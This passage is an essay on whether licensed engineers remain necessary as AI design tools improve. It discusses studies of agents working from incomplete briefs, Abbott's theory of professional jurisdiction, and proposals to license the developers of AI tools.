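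Jiang and colleagues tested how agents perform when the brief is incomplete. They asked engineers to describe each task as clearly and fully as possible, as if assigning it to a colleague, but no engineer wrote a complete request at the first attempt. Agents given these requests averaged 27 points and succeeded in 5% of runs. After the engineers spent a median of 65 minutes on clarification, the average rose to 75 points and the success rate to 76%.

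Much of the missing information was not engineering knowledge, so this result supports the context defence less strongly than it first appears to. In many failed runs, the agent had done reasonable work but delivered it in the wrong form, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. An AI reviewer, not a human colleague, had asked the questions that produced the better requests. When the engineers added their own advice about how to do the work, the average score fell from 77 to 74.

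Agents can also ask for missing information. In Qin and colleagues' tests, they sought clarification in about 96% of the attempts that called for it. A capable tool might ask how the builder will connect the beams, and the builder could answer without an engineer. The tool still needs somebody to notice facts that no one thought to ask about, such as a damp patch on a basement wall, and to vouch that the answers are true. A good site inspector could do much of that. If the tool could reliably work out what to ask, the person's role would be closer to supplying evidence than to exercising judgment.

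Clients may have preferences they haven't stated, such as how much floor vibration they will tolerate to save money. Those choices belong to the client, within the limits of the building code, and an engineer who makes them without telling the client is not exercising engineering judgment. A public infrastructure owner interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute cared about "whether the answer is right" and not much about whether a firm used AI.

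### Whose market does the rule protect?

A less flattering explanation is that engineers insist on keeping judgment in order to keep control of their work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for control of particular kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. He divided professional work into diagnosis, treatment, and the inference that connects them when the connection isn't obvious. Work that needs little inference becomes routine, and rivals can take it over. A profession can let subordinates do the routine parts and still control the field if it keeps the inference.

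NSPE's rule fits this description well. Software has taken over much of the calculation, drafting and code checking that engineers once did by hand, while "judgment" has stayed with the engineer. Because NCEES's Model Law doesn't define engineering judgment, engineers can redefine it whenever a tool takes over another task. NSPE also has a history of defending its members' market in the name of safety. Its Code once banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do inferior and dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

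The public-safety case for licensing is still serious. Most clients cannot tell a good foundation design from a bad one, and the people who will use the building have no say in choosing the engineer. A bad design may stand for 20 years before it fails, so the engineer's reputation suffers too late to protect anyone. Economists have often found that licensing raises prices, and have had more trouble showing that it raises quality. But few of their studies concern engineers, whose worst errors are rare and slow to appear.

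The way professional bodies have responded to new tools is also evidence against the view that they keep judgment with engineers purely out of self-interest. NSPE's panel accepted CADD, CD-ROMs and AI in turn, and the Texas board saw no need for a new rule on AI. If these bodies mainly wanted to protect engineers' working hours, they could have restricted the tools.

However, Abbott's account also predicts that engineers would be allowed to use tools. Engineers gain from a tool that makes them faster as long as the client still needs their seal, so a profession protecting its control over the work would welcome the software and keep requiring an engineer's signature.

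A better test of the profession's motives than its welcome of CADD is whether it gives up work when evidence shows that an engineer adds nothing. In much of the United States, a builder can already size the floor joists of an ordinary house from span tables in the building code, without an engineer. Experts exercised their judgment once, when they wrote the tables and set the limits on their use. If a design program built up a long, independently checked safety record on small standard buildings, legislators could propose exempting those buildings too, and the test would be whether the profession supported the proposal.

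### Licensing the people who build the tool

The span tables also suggest who could become responsible if a tool takes over more of the judgment. NSPE holds that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, NSPE asked for a licensed engineer or certified person to take part in AI development, with authority to approve or reject a project's methods.

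Responsibility would then fall on a named person at the developer as well as on the engineer who seals the drawings. NSPE doesn't explain how the two would share it. A sensible division would make the developer's engineer responsible for whether the program works within its stated limits, and the sealing engineer responsible for whether the job falls within those limits and whether the facts entered are correct. The fault would lie mostly with the developer if the program treated the office beam's ends as fixed without disclosing it, but with the sealing engineer if they entered the wrong end condition when prompted.

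The phrase "direct impact" may let many developers avoid licensing. A company that sells a drafting tool can argue that its product affects safety only indirectly, because an engineer reviews every sheet. That argument is reasonable while the review catches errors, but it weakens as the tool improves and the engineer makes fewer changes. The case for licensing developers is therefore strongest where the reliability defence fails.

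It is also hard to say who would need the licence. Large teams build general-purpose language models, and no single member could competently approve a model's use for footbridges, heat pumps and drains. The company that turns such a model into a structural design product is a more realistic candidate because it chooses the task, the limits and the tests. Few software developers have shown interest in being licensed. NCEES introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

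A disclaimer in the terms of use limits what a customer can claim from the software company, but it would not bind a licensing board. If developers were licensed, one who approved a dangerous program could lose the licence even if the company owed its customers nothing.
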